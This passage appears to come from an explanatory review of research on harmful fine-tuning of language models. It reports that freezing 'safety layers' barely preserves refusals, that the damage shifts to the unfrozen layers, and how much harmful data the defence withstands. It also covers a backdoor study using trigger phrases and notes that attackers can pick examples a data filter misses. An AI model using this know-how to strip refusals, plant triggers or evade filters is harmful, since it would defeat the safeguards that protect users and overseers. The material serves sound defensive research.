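| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 | 0–1 | 0 | 2–7 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

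Freezing the layers preserved almost no refusals. Llama refused 92 to 96% of the prompts before training and 0 to 1% afterward, about the same as when no layers were frozen. These runs used LoRA, but full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same refusal rate.

In some runs of OLMo 2 7B and Yi, the transition may lie slightly beyond the last frozen layer, so those runs are less clean tests. In Llama and OLMo 2 13B, the frozen layers extended past the transition in every run, and the models still stopped refusing.

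Lee and colleagues also checked whether they had frozen the wrong layers. They repeated the test on Li and colleagues' four models, freezing the layers Li and colleagues had published. The models refused 93 to 100% of the prompts before training and 0 to 19% after it. As a control, freezing the same number of layers higher in the network gave similar results. The best result was for Gemma 2B, which refused 12 to 19% of the prompts with the published layers frozen and 4 to 15% with the control layers frozen.

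Li and colleagues designed SPPFT partly for a fine-tuning service whose customers do not know which layers matter for safety. The customers' ignorance would not have prevented the damage here, because training adjusts whatever weights are not frozen to fit the examples, even if nobody chooses a different target.

### Where the damage moved

With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the damaged Llama and the healthy one produce identical hidden states up to layer 17 for the same text. Any information about refusing is still there at that point, so the later layers must have stopped turning it into a refusal.

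After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the later layers could still produce refusals, since copying in a healthy hidden state at layer 15 restored most of them. Damage in different parts of the network can therefore cause the same loss of refusal.

To follow the damage, Lee and colleagues froze progressively more of Llama, repeated the training and measured the transition depth each time:

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in three runs |
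|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Part of this movement is inevitable, because frozen layers are already healthy. Copying healthy states into them changes nothing, so the transition has to be above them. But the method does not force the transition to stay at layer 15 when layers 0 to 5 are frozen, or to move to layers 27 and 28 when it could have moved only to 18. In the other five models, the transition after freezing was two to nine layers above the last frozen layer.

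A test in the opposite direction gave the same result. Copying hidden states from the Llama model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen into the healthy model, at layers 28, 30 and 31, cut refusals from 93–95% to zero. States from a model trained in the same way on harmless data left refusals at 70 to 85%, so the effect did not come merely from copying in a fine-tuned model's states.

Freezing also concentrated the weight changes in the matrices left unfrozen. As the team froze more of Llama, the total change fell to 55% of its usual size, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%.

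The damage can also occur in the early layers. When only the first four layers could change, refusal rates fell to 32% or less in all six models. When only the last four could change, five of the models largely stopped refusing, but OLMo 2 13B still refused 57 to 69% of the prompts.

Both OLMo models refused more prompts when Lee and colleagues froze almost all the layers. With only the last two layers unfrozen, OLMo 2 7B refused 33 to 50% of the prompts and OLMo 2 13B refused 71 to 78%. With only the last layer unfrozen, they refused 66 to 73% and 90 to 96%, respectively. The other four models refused at most 13% in either case. Freezing the same number of layers from the last layer backward protected the OLMo models less, so the position of the frozen layers mattered here too.

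However, the poor results for late layers in *DiaBlo* suggest that a model may learn little of a customer's task if the customer can train only one or two late layers.

### Safe answers that are not refusals

Freezing helped more than the refusal rates indicate. In all six models, freezing the located layers reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, while the control usually made little difference. The reduction was small in Llama but large in OLMo 2 13B, where the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%.

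When the located layers were frozen, the share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% across the six models. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to teach people how to harass others online, Llama repeated the request and then advised people to be respectful and kind. The answers were mostly fluent, so the models had not simply broken down.

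Freezing the located layers protects a model, but the protection is far from complete and depends on which layers are frozen. In five of the six models, about half or more of the answers were still unsafe in every run.

When only the last four layers could change, Qwen refused just 1 to 3% of the prompts, but Llama Guard rated only 0 to 2% of its answers unsafe. Changes to the late layers can evidently stop a model from using its normal words of refusal without making it give harmful answers.

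### How much harmful data freezing can withstand

Freezing protects the model much better when it is trained on fewer harmful examples. After training on five, Llama refused 91 to 96% of the prompts with the located layers frozen, compared with 0 to 5% with nothing frozen and 16 to 24% with the control. The protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25.

At 25 harmful examples, freezing kept the refusal rate at 95 to 98% in OLMo 2 7B, but at only 21 to 52% in Tulu and 33 to 60% in Qwen. In Yi, the control worked almost as well as freezing the located layers, so the result provides little evidence about how important those layers are. Lee and colleagues could not test OLMo 2 13B at low numbers of harmful examples because it kept refusing even with nothing frozen.

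A service provider is more likely to receive a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama on sets of 100 examples, varying how many were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that Llama refused.

| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
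| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

The model also learned the ordinary task with the layers frozen, though slightly less well. At the 5% share, its loss on new examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with between 1.44 and 1.53 when every layer could change.

These results suggest that freezing can protect customers who accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data. It can also help people who download a model and want to keep it safe while training it on their own data. It does not protect against customers who deliberately include more harmful data, or against people who download the weights and don't want to freeze any layers.

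Even for an honest customer, it is unclear whether the limit depends on the share of harmful examples or their number. In Lee and colleagues' mixed data, 5% meant five examples, and Llama also withstood those five when it trained on them alone. Li and colleagues' models withstood 50 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones fairly well, which is also about 5%. The studies used different models and training settings, so we can't tell which quantity matters by comparing them. A customer with 10,000 examples, 1% of them harmful, would have a low share but 100 harmful examples. Training on sets of different sizes with the same number of harmful examples would help settle this.

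### Locating a behaviour and controlling it

Researchers had already found a similar problem with facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact is easiest to rewrite in the layer where causal tracing finds it. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, using the method that Meng and colleagues had developed for rewriting a single feed-forward matrix. For each edit, they calculated

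score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" as the Space Needle's location from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the model assigns the new answer a probability of 1.

Edits generally did not score higher in layers where tracing had found a stronger effect for the edited fact, which suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. Tracing also located many facts outside the usual range of layers 4 to 9, such as in layers 16 to 20, but edits within that range still worked.

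The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The last layer probably accounts for much of the first figure, since the average score was above 96% in every other layer tested. An edit can succeed almost anywhere in the network, so finding where the model recalls a fact helps little in choosing where to change it.

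Tracing may still be right about where recall happens. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, editing worked best near the traced layers. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact, the relationship disappeared. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative for a kind they designed to resemble tracing, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

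Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and made its answers more truthful by editing those heads' outputs. With the original simple edits, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits for each set of heads, random sets were often just as good. They then tried editing single heads, using 24 chosen at random. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, though none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

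These results come from editing truthfulness and facts, not from protecting refusal, but they help explain why freezing fails. A successful edit or patch shows that changing one place is enough to alter a behaviour. Freezing that place protects the behaviour only if no change elsewhere can alter it, which is much harder to show. To refuse to help a burglar, a model has to detect the harm in the request, turn this into a signal that favours refusing, and carry that signal through to the first words of its answer. Training can remove the refusal by disrupting any of these steps, so freezing the layers for one step leaves the others exposed.

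### The case for protecting particular layers

Defenders of layer-specific protection can argue that it is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. Li and colleagues proposed SPPFT for people who want to keep their own model safe, and for services that already filter out openly harmful data. Lee and colleagues' runs with 100 harmful examples alone are far from both cases. In runs closer to those cases, with harmless data or a few harmful examples, freezing the located layers often worked far better than freezing other layers.

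Further support comes from *Spectral Insights*, which linked the layers most important for fine-tuning to large shifts in a model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues trained three chat models on a small dataset with a backdoor, in which a trigger phrase led to harmful answers. They compared freezing the five layers with the largest shifts against freezing the five with the smallest. For prompts with the trigger, GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to this share of answers (%):

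| Layers frozen | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 22.0 | 74.3 |
| Five with the smallest shifts | 17.7 | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Five with the largest shifts | 9.0 | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Because both freezes cover five layers, the difference between their results is good evidence that position matters. The method also needs no harmful data to find the layers, which makes it easy for a provider to use. But Phi-3 still gave the worst kind of answer more than 40% of the time.

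Freezing may work best combined with a filter. If a customer's data accidentally included 60 harmful examples, a filter as good as the one Huang and colleagues tested would let through about five. Llama withstood that many with its layers frozen. A deliberate attacker could get more through by choosing examples that the filter tends to miss.

This is a good case for freezing as one safeguard among several, at least in models where someone has measured how much harmful data freezing can withstand. But a provider usually won't know how many harmful examples got past the filter, so it would also need to test the finished model on harmful prompts before the customer uses it. Such a test could catch an ordinary loss of refusal whichever layers caused it, but would probably miss a backdoor unless the prompts happened to include the trigger.
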